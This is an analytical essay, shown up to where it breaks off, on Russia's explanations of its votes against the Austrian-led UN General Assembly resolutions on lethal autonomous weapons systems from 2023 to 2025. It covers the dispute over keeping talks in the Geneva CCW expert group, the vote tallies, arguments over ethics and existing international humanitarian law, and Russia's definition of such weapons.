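# Russia's explanations of its votes against the UN General Assembly resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons

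## What did the resolutions say, and how did Russia vote?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a more precise definition. Between 2023 and 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted three Austrian-led resolutions on these weapons. Russia voted against the first two and explained both votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Draft L.56 (A/C.1/78/L.56) became resolution 78/241 in 2023, and draft L.77 (A/C.1/79/L.77) became resolution 79/62 in 2024.

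### Two places to talk

Diplomats had discussed LAWS in Geneva for years before the Assembly voted on them. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one on mines and booby traps. Since 2017 the treaty's members have run a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. It works by consensus, which in CCW practice means that any state party can block a decision.

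In 2023, CCW members told the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This left open whether the agreement would be a treaty or something weaker. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks.

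The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a text. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, which includes all 193 member states. Drafts have preambular paragraphs (PP), which give the reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs (OP), which request or decide something. A delegation can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph before the committee votes on the whole draft. If the committee approves the draft, the full Assembly, or plenary, takes the final vote some weeks later.

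Even that final vote creates no legal duty for a government, whether it votes yes or no. As Computer Weekly (2023) noted when it covered L.56, only the Security Council's resolutions bind states. The vote does put governments' positions on record, and it can give the UN's own staff work to do.

An explanation of vote is a short statement, made before or after the vote, in which a delegation puts its reasons on record. It does not affect the count, but it lets a government attach conditions to a yes vote or explain a no vote. The verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) includes several of these statements. The United States voted for L.56 but warned that it did not support a process parallel to the Geneva talks. Argentina also voted in favour, then recalled that it had co-sponsored a proposal for a binding protocol under the CCW. Iran abstained and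 gave four reasons, the first being that the draft did not define the weapons.

The committee's chair kept explanations of votes separate from general statements. When Colombia's delegate asked to make a general statement during the explanations, the chair allowed it only as an exception. Russia's delegate, Belousov, raised a point of order to ask the chair to consult delegations before allowing another exception.

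### What the Assembly asked for in 2023

Austria submitted L.56 on 11 October 2023. It had four operative paragraphs:

- In OP1 the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the challenges that these weapons raise, in particular through the GGE.
- In OP2 it asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on LAWS and to write a report.
- In OP3 it asked the Secretary-General to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry as well.
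- In OP4 it put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The draft contained no ban, no moratorium and no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and it set up no new body. The report it requested appeared in August 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. No government had to contribute. The American vote is decent evidence that the text committed states to little, since the US delegate said in the same explanation that the time was not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument.

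A government wary of where the process was heading would have looked at OP4, because an agenda item gives states a fixed occasion to table the next draft. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the item as "a further platform within UN fora" on which states could pursue action. The timing also mattered, because on 5 October 2023, six days before Austria submitted its draft, Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had jointly called for a binding instrument by 2026. The requests were small, but some of the people who welcomed them openly wanted much more to follow.

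### The four paragraphs Russia opposed in 2023

The First Committee took up L.56 on 1 November 2023. Delegations had requested separate votes on eleven paragraphs, seven in the preamble and all four operative ones. Belousov spoke first that morning, before any voting, and said Russia would vote against the draft as a whole and against four of those paragraphs (PP6, PP7, OP3 and OP4), and abstain on the other seven. The roll calls in the UN General Assembly's record match this announcement.

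PP6 referred to human rights, and PP7 acknowledged conferences on autonomous weapons held outside the CCW. Iran's delegate objected to both. He said human rights had no place in a First Committee draft. He also said that PP7 referred to an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States", and that a global document should not acknowledge regional meetings. He did not name the event. States voted to keep PP6 by 148 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and PP7 by 147 to 4, with 11 abstentions.

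The two operative paragraphs had even fewer opponents. OP3, the invitation to outside organisations, passed by 152 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. OP4, the agenda item, passed by 154 to 3, also with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against both.

Belousov complained that the draft dwelt one-sidedly on the risks of LAWS, yet Russia only abstained on PP3 and PP4, the paragraphs that set out those concerns. It also abstained on PP1, which affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and on OP2, which requested the Secretary-General's report, the one substantial piece of work in the resolution. OP2 passed by 150 votes to none with 16 abstentions. Russia opposed the provisions for organisations other than states to contribute to the report and for the Assembly to return to the subject a year later.

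India, like Russia, voted against L.56 as a whole. It opposed PP1, PP4 and PP6 and abstained on OP3 and OP4. India objected to what the Assembly would affirm about the law and the dangers of the weapons, while Russia objected mostly to who would take part in the discussion and where it would happen. Both objected to the human rights paragraph. Belarus and Mali voted as Russia did on all eleven paragraphs. Niger abstained on all eleven and then voted against the whole.

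These votes are limited evidence, because an abstention is not approval and Belousov attacked the draft's treatment of risks, ethics and law at some length. Russia may have voted no only on the paragraphs it minded most. That would still support much the same conclusion, since those paragraphs widened the discussion beyond the Geneva group.

### What changed in 2024

L.77 went further. According to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, the Assembly would affirm that international law, this time including international criminal law, applies to autonomous weapons. It would reaffirm that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of war. It would also voice concern about an arms race, miscalculation and escalation, and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.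 Austria's delegate said the draft built on the 2023 text and responded to the Secretary-General's report.

The new practical step was a set of informal consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes these as the first New York talks on the subject to include all states. According to Human Rights Watch, observer states and international and regional organisations could also take part.

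Informal consultations let states exchange views but cannot oblige them to do anything, and negotiating a treaty would need a separate mandate. Still, holding meetings was a significant step beyond 2023, when the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather opinions in a written report. In 2024 it gave governments a second forum to discuss LAWS, outside the consensus procedure that lets Russia block decisions in Geneva.

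The committee voted on 5 November 2024, and this time Russia spoke after the vote. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) is dated 6 November. According to the ministry, Russia voted against the draft and ten of its paragraphs (PP1, PP9, PP10, PP13 and OP7 to OP12) and abstained on all the others put to separate votes.

The Russian delegate gave the subject of only one of those ten paragraphs, OP9, which provided for the informal consultations. Russia saw no "added value" in them. Some of the neighbouring paragraphs probably also concerned the consultations, since the ten include every paragraph from OP7 to OP12, and rules on who may attend a meeting would naturally appear next to the decision to hold it.

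In the four preambular paragraphs, Russia was probably objecting to things its delegate criticised elsewhere in the statement, such as the language about "challenges", "concerns" and "negative consequences", and the weight given to human rights and ethics. It may also have been objecting to resolution 78/241, which the delegate described as an attempt to undermine the GGE. The delegate also complained that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which in Russia's view could confuse the Geneva experts' work on a common description. But Russia did not match these complaints to paragraph numbers, so any pairing is a guess.

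Russia opposed ten paragraphs, up from four, but some of the increase can be explained without assuming a much harder line. L.77 was longer, so there was more to oppose, and it included a new meeting in New York, the kind of proposal Russia had voted against the year before. Russia also gave largely the same reasons as before, that the discussion should stay in the GGE and that existing law already covers LAWS.

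The English texts of both explanations are translations from Russian. The English version of Belousov's 2023 speech is from the UN record, and the ministry labels its English version of the 2024 statement unofficial.

### The results

The table gives the votes on each draft as a whole. The 2024 plenary figures come from the voting data for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

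| Draft and stage | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L.56, First Committee | 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Resolution 78/241, plenary | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| L.77, First Committee | 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Resolution 79/62, plenary | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |

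Only Belarus and Russia voted no all four times. By the 2024 plenary, India had switched from no to abstaining, and Mali and Niger had switched from no to yes. North Korea abstained in the 2023 committee vote but voted no in 2024.

The abstentions are a poor guide to sympathy with Russia. In December 2024 the abstainers included China, Iran and Syria, but also Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. The six European countries had all voted for L.56 in the committee a year earlier, and agreement with Russia is unlikely to explain their greater caution.

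It was also not unusual for Russia to stand nearly alone in votes on conventional weapons. At the same meeting in November 2023, it cast the only vote against the draft on the treaty banning cluster munitions (139 to 1) and the draft on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines (161 to 1). It was again the only opponent of the drafts on both treaties in 2024. But it abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty draft in 2023, and in both years it let the Assembly's regular resolution on the CCW go through the committee without a vote, so it had no general objection to the Assembly passing resolutions about that treaty.

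Austria's campaign continued with a third draft, L.41, after the two votes that Russia explained. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The plenary adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). These totals do not show which states voted against.

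The same resolution put LAWS on the agenda again for autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* most likely refers to the committee's vote that autumn, because 163 matches none of the earlier votes.

The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (80/57), also turned back towards Geneva. In it, the General Assembly asked the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Russia had given both of its explanations before that change, when each new Austrian draft added something in New York.

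## Why did Russia want the discussion kept in Geneva?

Russia's main complaint about the first two drafts was that they would draw the discussion of LAWS away from the group of experts in Geneva. Plenty of other governments also wanted to keep the discussion there, but many of them voted for the resolutions. This makes it harder to see why Russia's preference for Geneva, though understandable, should lead it to vote against them.

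### The case in 2023

Belousov's speech, in the UN General Assembly's record, moves back and forth between the choice of forum, the law and the merits of the weapons. The part about the forum comes to six claims:

1. The group of experts works well and adopts substantive reports, including one in 2023.
2. All the key states that research and use the technology take part in it.
3. It strikes "a reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and states' legitimate defence interests.
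4. It should continue on its present terms, with a mandate for discussion and decisions by consensus.
5. CCW members have already confirmed its role, in 11 guiding principles on LAWS and in the outcome document of the December 2021 Review Conference.
6. The sponsors of L.56 intend to move the subject to the UN, which would dilute the group's work and divide the discussion.

Belousov concluded that the group was "the only and best forum" for LAWS and that the draft aimed to undermine it.

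Other delegations disagreed about how well the group was doing. Japan's delegate pointed to the consensus in the 2023 report that states must not use LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. Egypt's delegate called progress "quite minimal". Many of the governments that later wrote to the Secretary-General were also frustrated, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

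The worry about a second track has a precedent. While CCW members were trying to agree on rules for cluster munitions, a group of states negotiated a separate ban through the Oslo process. Brazil's delegate recalled this at the same meeting in November 2023, and said that a parallel negotiation had not been consistent with strengthening the CCW. Belousov, explaining Russia's vote on the cluster munitions draft, complained that the treaty's supporters had prepared it hastily and outside the UN. He did not connect that treaty with LAWS, but the experience gave Russia some reason to be suspicious when a second discussion opened. The comparison is limited, though, because Austria brought its drafts to the UN, where Russia has a seat.

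### What Russia added in 2024

In 2024 the Russian delegate had something more concrete to object to, because L.77 provided for meetings in New York. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the delegate said the sponsors' main objective was to launch a parallel track with new participants, "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity".

The delegate then argued that discussion in New York would add nothing. The Geneva experts had been discussing the legal, technical and military sides of LAWS for years. Their meetings were already open to states outside the CCW and to relevant international bodies, so on this argument nobody needed a second forum to be heard.

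Russia also thought the meetings could make it harder for CCW members to narrow their differences. The delegate did not explain how. Presumably a government that disliked a compromise in Geneva could hold out for a better text in New York. That is a reasonable concern about any two overlapping negotiations, but it is a weaker objection to two days of informal talks that could not decide anything.

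### "Only", "best" and "optimal"

Russia came back to the subject three times in the First Committee in autumn 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy head of the Russian delegation, made two general statements in October, and a Russian delegate explained the vote on the third Austrian draft, L.41, in November. A working paper on military AI by the Russian Federation (2026) followed in June 2026. The descriptions of the Geneva group or of the CCW vary:

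| Date | Occasion | Description in English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Explanation of vote on L.56 | "the only and best forum" |
| 6 November 2024 | Explanation of vote on L.77 | "the only optimal one" |
| 24 October 2025 | General statement on conventional weapons | "the best suited platform" |
| 27 October 2025 | General statement, partly on military AI | "the best forum" |
| 6 November 2025 | Explanation of vote on L.41 | "the only optimal platform" |
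| June 2026 | Working paper on military AI | "the optimal platform" |

Russia used "only" in all three explanations of vote and left it out on the other occasions, when it was also talking about military AI more widely. The change from "only" to "best suited" does not appear to be a softening over time, because Vorontsov (2025) used "best suited" in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* thirteen days before a colleague went back to "only".

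The translator may have introduced the difference between "best" and "optimal". The November 2025 wording comes from an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), which contains errors such as "Opinion 3" for "OP3".

Russia accepts a UN forum for military AI in general. Vorontsov (2025), in a second statement under the same title, did not object to the UN Disarmament Commission discussing topics that other bodies were not already discussing. The commission is open to all UN members and works by consensus. Vorontsov also took "particular pride" in the fact that Russia had started a UN working group on information security, which had produced four consensus reports.

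So Russia does not object in general to discussing new military technology at the UN. It may just want to avoid two bodies doing the same work, which is the reason Vorontsov gave. But the forums Russia praises also work by consensus, unlike the First Committee, and Russia may prefer them for that reason. Both motives fit what Russia said and probably reinforce each other.

### The 2025 explanation

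In November 2025 the Russian delegate said again that the discussion belonged under the CCW, and called the plan to put LAWS on the Assembly's next agenda an attempt to exert pressure. Russia voted against L.41 as a whole.

Russia's new complaint was about operative paragraph 3, which refers to future negotiations. Its delegate said the sponsors were copying only the parts of the experts' mandate that suited them, and were trying to decide the outcome in advance and revise the mandate.

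The complaint has some merit, because the sponsors did specify an outcome that the mandate had left open. Israel's delegate made much the same complaint and also voted no, after abstaining in 2023. But Russia's objection had changed, and it now opposed what the sponsors hoped the Geneva discussions would produce.

### Had CCW members agreed on a single forum?

Belousov cited the guiding principles and the 2021 Review Conference as confirmation that the group was the only forum. The principles, which CCW members adopted in 2019, do not confirm this. In the last one, members called the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject and noted that it seeks to balance military necessity with humanitarian considerations. That supports what Russia said about balance, but members can call one framework appropriate without ruling out others.

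The Review Conference document is similarly limited as evidence, because CCW members could decide to continue their own talks but could not rule out other talks on behalf of the whole UN membership. Under Article 11 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may consider the principles governing disarmament.

When explaining their votes in 2023, the United States called the CCW "uniquely appropriate", and South Korea wanted the group to remain the "central and unique forum", which is close to Russia's position. Australia, Japan and Poland called the CCW "most appropriate". Pakistan wanted the group to develop a new protocol, with other disarmament bodies playing a complementary role on the wider questions of military AI. These six CCW members mostly agreed with Russia about the forum's value, but they all voted for L.56.

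The sponsors answered Russia mainly through the wording of the resolutions. Poland's delegate found the link to the Geneva group in L.56 satisfactory. Türkiye's delegate appreciated amendments that emphasised the CCW but still saw a risk of "a parallel and competing process", and abstained. In 2024 the sponsors went further with resolution 79/62, which requires the New York consultations to be in "full complementarity" with the group, according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office.

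Some supporters of the resolutions gave Russia grounds to doubt that the new process would only complement the Geneva talks, as promised. Human Rights Watch welcomed resolution 79/62 because it "creates a new forum", which is roughly what Russia had accused the sponsors of doing. Campaigners may, however, hope for more than the sponsors plan.

The damage Russia predicted is hard to find in the first two years. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the committee approved L.56, CCW members agreed by consensus on the group's new mandate, which allowed up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Russia did not block it. In October 2025, five months after the New York consultations, Vorontsov welcomed the group's "substantive work" and expected it to reach meaningful results. The group might have done better without the Assembly's attention, but Russia described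 its progress positively.

### How open is the Geneva group?

The CCW had 128 parties in November 2026, so at least 65 UN members, about a third, had not joined it. Russia replies that they can still attend the discussions in Geneva.

Brazil's delegate largely confirmed this in 2023. Brazil had just chaired the group for two years, and the delegate said that observer states, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations took an active part in its discussions. Brazil still voted for L.56, on the understanding that the group "might benefit from fresher views". Indonesia also voted yes, and its delegate valued the draft as a step towards a dialogue that included states outside the convention.

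States outside the CCW can attend the Geneva group as observers, but they cannot block a text, so the consensus rule protects only the treaty's members. The third of UN members outside the treaty therefore lack the protection that is Russia's main reason for valuing the group.

Iran's delegate took nearly the opposite position to Russia's, saying in 2023 that the group should focus on CCW members and that attempts to broaden its reach were inconsistent with proper multilateral diplomacy. But in 2025 Russia's delegate called it counterproductive for civil society, academics and industry to discuss LAWS on an equal footing with governments. Observers' existing access was also disputed at the Review Conference in November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

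### The New York consultations of May 2025

The meetings Russia had opposed took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2* (Acheson, 2025), at least 96 states took an active part. Acheson wrote the editorial for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants a treaty.

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Russia as speaking twice on the first day of the consultations, once after a briefing by the chair of the Geneva group and once in the session on law. It does not list Russia as a speaker in the sessions on humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. Acheson reports that Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States objected to any "parallel" workstream.

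Australia raised similar worries on behalf of a much larger group of 21 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The group warned that a process outside the group of experts "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (quoted in Acheson). None of the 21 had voted against the resolution that set up the consultations.

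Brazil's delegate replied to the critics that states in multilateral forums increasingly behaved as if they had a unilateral veto, even over agendas. Egypt's delegate replied that technology had outpaced diplomacy, and asked whether the Geneva group was trying to hit a moving target with an outdated mandate.

Belousov's point about key states is a good reason to value the Geneva group, but those states came to New York as well. China, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States all spoke there after the chair's briefing. In 2023, Poland's delegate had argued that other forums often lack the technical and diplomatic capacity, which is a better reason to prefer Geneva.

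Stop Killer Robots thought the consultations added something, because delegates spent time on subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights law, international criminal law and ethics. This was unlikely to persuade Russia, which thought the drafts already gave human rights and ethics too much weight. Much of the disagreement over "added value" is about what belongs in the discussion. The Geneva group's own chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was more welcoming than Russia. In the opening briefing (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), he thanked the UN's disarmament office for the opportunity to speak and welcomed the interest of those new to the process. A chair would be polite in any case, so this is only slight evidence that the group did not feel threatened.

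### Did the argument require a vote against?

Governments that shared Russia's concern voted in different ways. The United States also objected to a parallel process, but voted yes in 2023 because the Secretary-General's report could feed into the Geneva talks. South Africa also supported L.56 as a whole but abstained on OP2, the request for that report, partly because it thought states should respect the integrity of the Geneva process. China abstained and made nearly the same argument as Russia, that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing ones. Iran abstained too, for reasons that partly overlapped with Russia's.

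India is the most useful comparison because it also voted no at first but had switched to yes by 2025. Its delegate still called the CCW "the appropriate forum" that year, but credited the sponsors with trying to accommodate India's concerns. Russia voted against the same draft, for the third year running.

Russia's preference for Geneva can justify abstaining or voting yes with reservations, but it does not by itself explain three votes against. Russia also opposed any legally binding instrument on LAWS, as it stated in 2023. That opposition gave it a reason to resist the resolutions wherever the talks took place.

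Voting no also gave Russia an argument it used later. In its June 2026 working paper, Russia said that international discussion of military AI should rest on documents that all states support. It said that resolutions 78/241 and 79/62, among others, did not qualify because a number of countries had voted against them or distanced themselves from them.

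## Why did Russia reject the resolutions' view of the weapons and the law?

Russia would probably have objected to much of the Austrian drafts even if the sponsors had submitted them in Geneva, because it also disagreed with how they treated risks, ethics and the law. It explained its views on these subjects more fully in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General on resolution 78/241.

In that submission, Russia called it "premature" to discuss agreeing on rules and rejected "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a sufficient say over each use of force. These positions are easy to misattribute to its explanations of vote.

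### Did the drafts ignore the benefits?

Belousov told the First Committee in 2023 that LAWS could be more efficient than human operators and make errors less likely. He also said they reduced the risks of "the human factor", and that L.56 reflected none of this. Russia explained in its submission that the human factor meant operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, and their moral, religious and ethical attitudes. It added that more accurate targeting could reduce unintended strikes on civilians.

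Russia gave little evidence that these weapons have the advantages it claimed. According to the UN General Assembly's record, Belousov said that presentations to the Geneva group had "convincingly" shown, with concrete examples, that such weapons help with defence, terrorist threats and mines. He did not name a presentation or repeat an example. In the submission, Russia called the advantages "common knowledge" and cited no tests or figures.

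*Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, gives a little more detail. It lists Russia, China, Israel and South Korea as having given presentations and mentions uses such as protecting dams and bridges, but it reports no results. It also summarises the case against a ban as resting on the claim that true LAWS do not exist yet. If they don't, the presentations must have been about existing, highly automated systems and are only indirect evidence about fully autonomous ones.

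The claim that autonomous weapons can avoid harm caused by human operators is reasonable, because soldiers get tired, panic and take revenge, and machines do not. Israel also told the Secretary-General that such weapons may serve humanitarian as well as military ends. But an operator's moral attitudes can also prevent harm, since a soldier may hold fire out of mercy. Serbia, in its submission, called empathy perhaps the most important feature in deciding how to use a weapon.

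The Secretary-General did list benefits of these weapons in his 2024 report to the UN General Assembly (A/79/88): improved safety and efficiency, better compliance with international humanitarian law, less risk to military personnel, fewer errors caused by an operator's condition or beliefs, and more efficient use of labour. The point about operator error closely follows Russia's submission.

The process that Russia voted against did put its argument about the weapons' benefits on record. Guterres's report gives the benefits one paragraph, after 34 on challenges and concerns (not all of them critical), and his own conclusions do not mention them. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". When Russia repeated its complaint in November 2024, it was partly right about the emphasis, but the discussion now included benefits.

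### Can ethics justify a ban?

In objecting to the ethical language, Russia refers to the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, proposed it when governments could not agree on a complete code of the laws of war. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in situations that no treaty covers. The clause also appears in the preamble to the CCW, the treaty under which Russia prefers to address these weapons.

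In all three texts Russia argued, in nearly the same words, that humanity, public conscience and human rights cannot be the "absolute" and "sole" condition for banning or restricting a type of weapon. This does not make them irrelevant, and taken literally the claim is hard to dispute. But L.56 contained no ban, so it did not contradict the claim.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants bans for legal as well as ethical reasons. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's report, it proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, and gave a legal reason first. Such a weapon matches what its sensors detect against a general target profile, which is unlikely to account for all the signs that a person is surrendering, wounded or otherwise protected. The Red Cross also argued that killing by a machine process undermines the user's agency and the victim's dignity.

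PIR Center defends Russia's position by arguing that the Martens clause can only be used to judge people, including those who program and launch a weapon, because nobody can demand humanity from a machine. That is true, but many critics are judging people too, because they object to the human decision to let a machine choose whom to kill. Egypt's delegate made a related point in 2023, saying that an algorithm might determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical.

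PIR Center also proposes that new bans should require clear evidence that a weapon's use can never comply with the core principles of IHL. This test is hard to reconcile with the CCW's 1995 ban on lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, which members adopted before any army had used such lasers on a large scale. A laser can be aimed at a single soldier, so it is not necessarily indiscriminate, and governments had disagreed about whether blinding a soldier was worse than killing one. Moral revulsion helped settle the disagreement, and Russia later joined the protocol containing the ban.

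The ban on blinding lasers supports acting early, but it does not show that LAWS deserve the same treatment. States could define blinding lasers by the injury they cause, whereas a ban on LAWS would depend on how a weapon chooses its target and could affect many kinds of weapons with very different effects.

Pointing to IHL does not address the use of these weapons by police, because IHL governs armed conflict, while human rights law also applies outside it. Amnesty International, in its contribution to the Secretary-General's report, argued that police need human abilities such as persuasion and negotiation to avoid or minimise force. Russia could reply that policing is not the business of a disarmament committee.

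### Is existing law enough?

Russia's argument about the law is stronger than its argument about the weapons' benefits. IHL applies to every weapon, including new ones. A commander who launches a weapon that cannot tell a barracks from a school may break the law, whether a person or a computer picks the target. In its submission, Russia said IHL already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate use of LAWS, attacks on civilians, and attacks without precautions to protect them. It placed responsibility on the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use.

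Russia also relied on Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It noted that the article does not prescribe how to conduct these reviews or oblige governments to publish the results. Russia concluded that states handle the reviews well themselves and need no common procedure, though it did not object to voluntary exchanges of good practice.

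Critics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because outsiders cannot tell whether a government has reviewed a weapon properly, or at all. PIR Center, which otherwise supports Russia's position, acknowledges that the vast majority of states have no review procedure, though the law requires one. Some important military powers, including the United States, India and Israel, have not joined the protocol.

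The Red Cross's proposals partly restate existing law. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour and effects a user cannot predict, explain and limit. It argues that users already need to be able to do all three to direct an attack lawfully. Russia could fairly ask why that needs a treaty. One answer is that a general duty to take precautions leaves room for disagreement about how much uncertainty is acceptable. The Red Cross's other proposals, such as the ban on targeting people and limits on the number of attacks, are more definite. Russia did not address those proposals in its explanations or its submission.

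In their replies to the Secretary-General, several governments shared Russia's view that existing law was sufficient, while others saw gaps or wanted to spell out how the law applied. Russia was willing to discuss "modalities" for applying IHL to LAWS, which suggests that it did not think every question had an obvious answer. In 2023, Australia's delegate also wanted to clarify existing law, but as a step before negotiating a treaty, whereas Russia saw the faithful application of existing law as the solution.

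### Treaties, deadlines and "premature"

In 2023, Belousov opposed both "any international legally binding instrument" on LAWS and a moratorium on developing or using them. In 2024, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the delegate opposed "artificial prohibitions", "artificial deadlines" and any attempt to prejudge the outcome of the talks. The delegate did not repeat the sentence about a binding instrument, but Russia's position had probably not changed, since the delegate still said existing law needed no adapting.

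In its submission, made between those two speeches, Russia called it "premature" to hold discussions aimed at agreeing on "rules of behaviour". That phrase could include rules that are not legally binding, so Russia was reluctant to discuss even something weaker than a treaty.

In its unofficial English translation, Russia sees no convincing reasons for "immediate restrictions and bans". The Russian text, in the United Nations' *Смертоносные автономные системы вооружений* (2024), does not contain the word "immediate" there and refers to a lack of convincing grounds, as of today, for any new restrictions or bans.

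"As of today" and "premature" suggest that Russia might change its mind later, but Belousov's 2023 statement had no such qualification. Russia did not say in any of the three texts what would make the time right, so it is hard to tell whether it was asking for more time or refusing permanently.

Other governments shared some of the doubts about timing. South Korea's delegate said in 2023 that an arbitrary deadline would be unhelpful, and Australia and the United States thought it was too early to negotiate a treaty. All three voted for L.56, which set no deadline. In his report, Guterres repeated the 2026 target for a treaty because he saw "a strong sense that time is running out" for preventive action.

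With 2026 almost over and no treaty agreed, Russia can say the target was unrealistic. Supporters of the deadline can reply that talks without one were not producing a treaty either. Even PIR Center wrote that the Geneva discussions "largely lack a goal to work towards", and gave this as one reason for their slow progress.

### "Lethal autonomous" or just "autonomous"?

Russia's delegate warned in 2024 that mixing these two terms in L.77 could create legal uncertainty. This is a fair point about drafting, since a system that attacks only unmanned radar stations is an autonomous weapon, but a reader might not call it lethal. The Secretary-General found that states disagreed about the word "lethal". Some wanted it as a reference to lethal force. Others argued that lethality depends on how a weapon is used, or that the word has no basis in IHL, since force that does not kill can also be illegal.

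The inconsistency would probably do less damage than Russia implied. The resolution imposes no legal duties, so the inconsistency could not make a weapon lawful or unlawful, though later negotiating texts might repeat it. Russia's own definition does little to clarify the disputed word, because it doesn't say what makes a weapon lethal.

### Which weapons does Russia's definition cover?

In its submission Russia defined a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" meant for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia also wanted any agreed definition to allow for future technology and not to rely on a weapon's functions alone. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon by its functions, as one designed to select and engage targets after activation without needing human intervention.

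This difference matters a lot for a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a person or its own sensors find a target, and then attacks. Suppose a crew launches one programmed to search a ten-kilometre square for forty minutes and hit the first air-defence radar it recognises, and nobody approves the strike.

A loitering munition that does everything itself after launch is an unmanned weapon, but Russia's definition appears to exclude it, however autonomous it is, because it is also a munition. The original Russian text excludes anything that is a *боеприпас* (munition), and the usual Russian name for a loitering munition contains that word. The official English translation uses "ammunition", which may wrongly make readers think only of bullets and shells. Russia did not discuss loitering munitions in the submission, so it may not have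 intended to exclude them.

Under the Red Cross's definition, the same weapon counts as autonomous because its sensors trigger the attack. The Red Cross would prohibit it if the crew had set it to look for people. Because its target is a radar, it could be lawful if the user can predict and limit its effects and follows the proposed restrictions on targets, time and place.

| System | Russia's definition | Red Cross's definition |
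|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Not covered, because it is a munition | Covered |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks the target | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reusable drone that picks targets and drops bombs on them | Covered if no operator is involved | Covered |
| Unarmed supply vehicle that drives itself | Covered on a literal reading, as a support system | Not covered, because it does not attack |
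| Air-defence gun that fires automatically while a crew watches | Depends on whether watching counts as involvement | Covered |

Russia may have excluded munitions from its definition to avoid including homing missiles and torpedoes, which armies have used for decades. That would be a sensible aim, but the exclusion means that a bomb-dropping drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and a loitering munition does not, even if both choose the same target in the same way. The Red Cross's definition avoids this inconsistency but includes some air-defence systems already in service. Several states told the Secretary-General that such systems should not count as LAWS.

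### Can a system without an operator have an off switch?

The submission seems to contradict itself on the operator's role. Russia defined LAWS as working without any operator involvement, but also wanted an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to change how they work or shut them down. Its measures for reducing risk included continuous monitoring by an operator who can stop a mission in an emergency.

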